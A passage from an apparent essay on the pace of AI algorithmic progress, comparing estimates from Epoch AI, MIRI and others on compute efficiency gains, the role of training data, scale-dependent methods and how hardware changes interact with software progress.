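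An independent estimate supports this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models and tests on a single scale, which allows comparison of models that were never given the same test. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the work, combined this scale with data on training runs and estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability level falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations two years later.

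Other estimates vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older figure of threefold a year for 2012 to 2023 and calculates 16-fold to 60-fold a year since then. The higher numbers describe how quickly the most economical models match a level that others have already reached, which is easier than reaching it first.

Gains described as "algorithmic" also include better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of each year's public training methods and each year's public text collections. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12 and better training methods by a factor of 3.7, for a combined factor of 44 over six years, or about 1.9 a year. The test used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶,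 and some methods help more as training runs grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a design that saves 10% on a small run might be four times as efficient on a very large one. In that case, some apparent software progress would depend on having large computers.

None of these gains required rewiring a chip. In Jouppi and colleagues' two examples, changing links and software settings together made training 1.2 to 2.3 times as fast. At a sixfold improvement per year, algorithms give a 1.2-fold gain in about five weeks and a 2.3-fold gain in under six months. The two kinds of gain multiply, so a company would benefit from having both.

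Faster hardware also speeds up the research that produces better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45

If rearranging links made every experiment run 2.3 times as fast, the last term would grow by a factor of 2.3^0.45, and software would improve about 1.45 times as quickly. A company would get the same substantial benefit by buying 2.3 times as many fixed chips.

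Researchers made these gains on chips built for matrix multiplication, so every estimate of past progress is biased toward methods that suit those chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* counts the switch in 2017 and 2018 to transformers, which suit those chips, among the largest improvements. If Hooker is right about the hardware lottery, equally good methods that need different circuits may be missing from the record.
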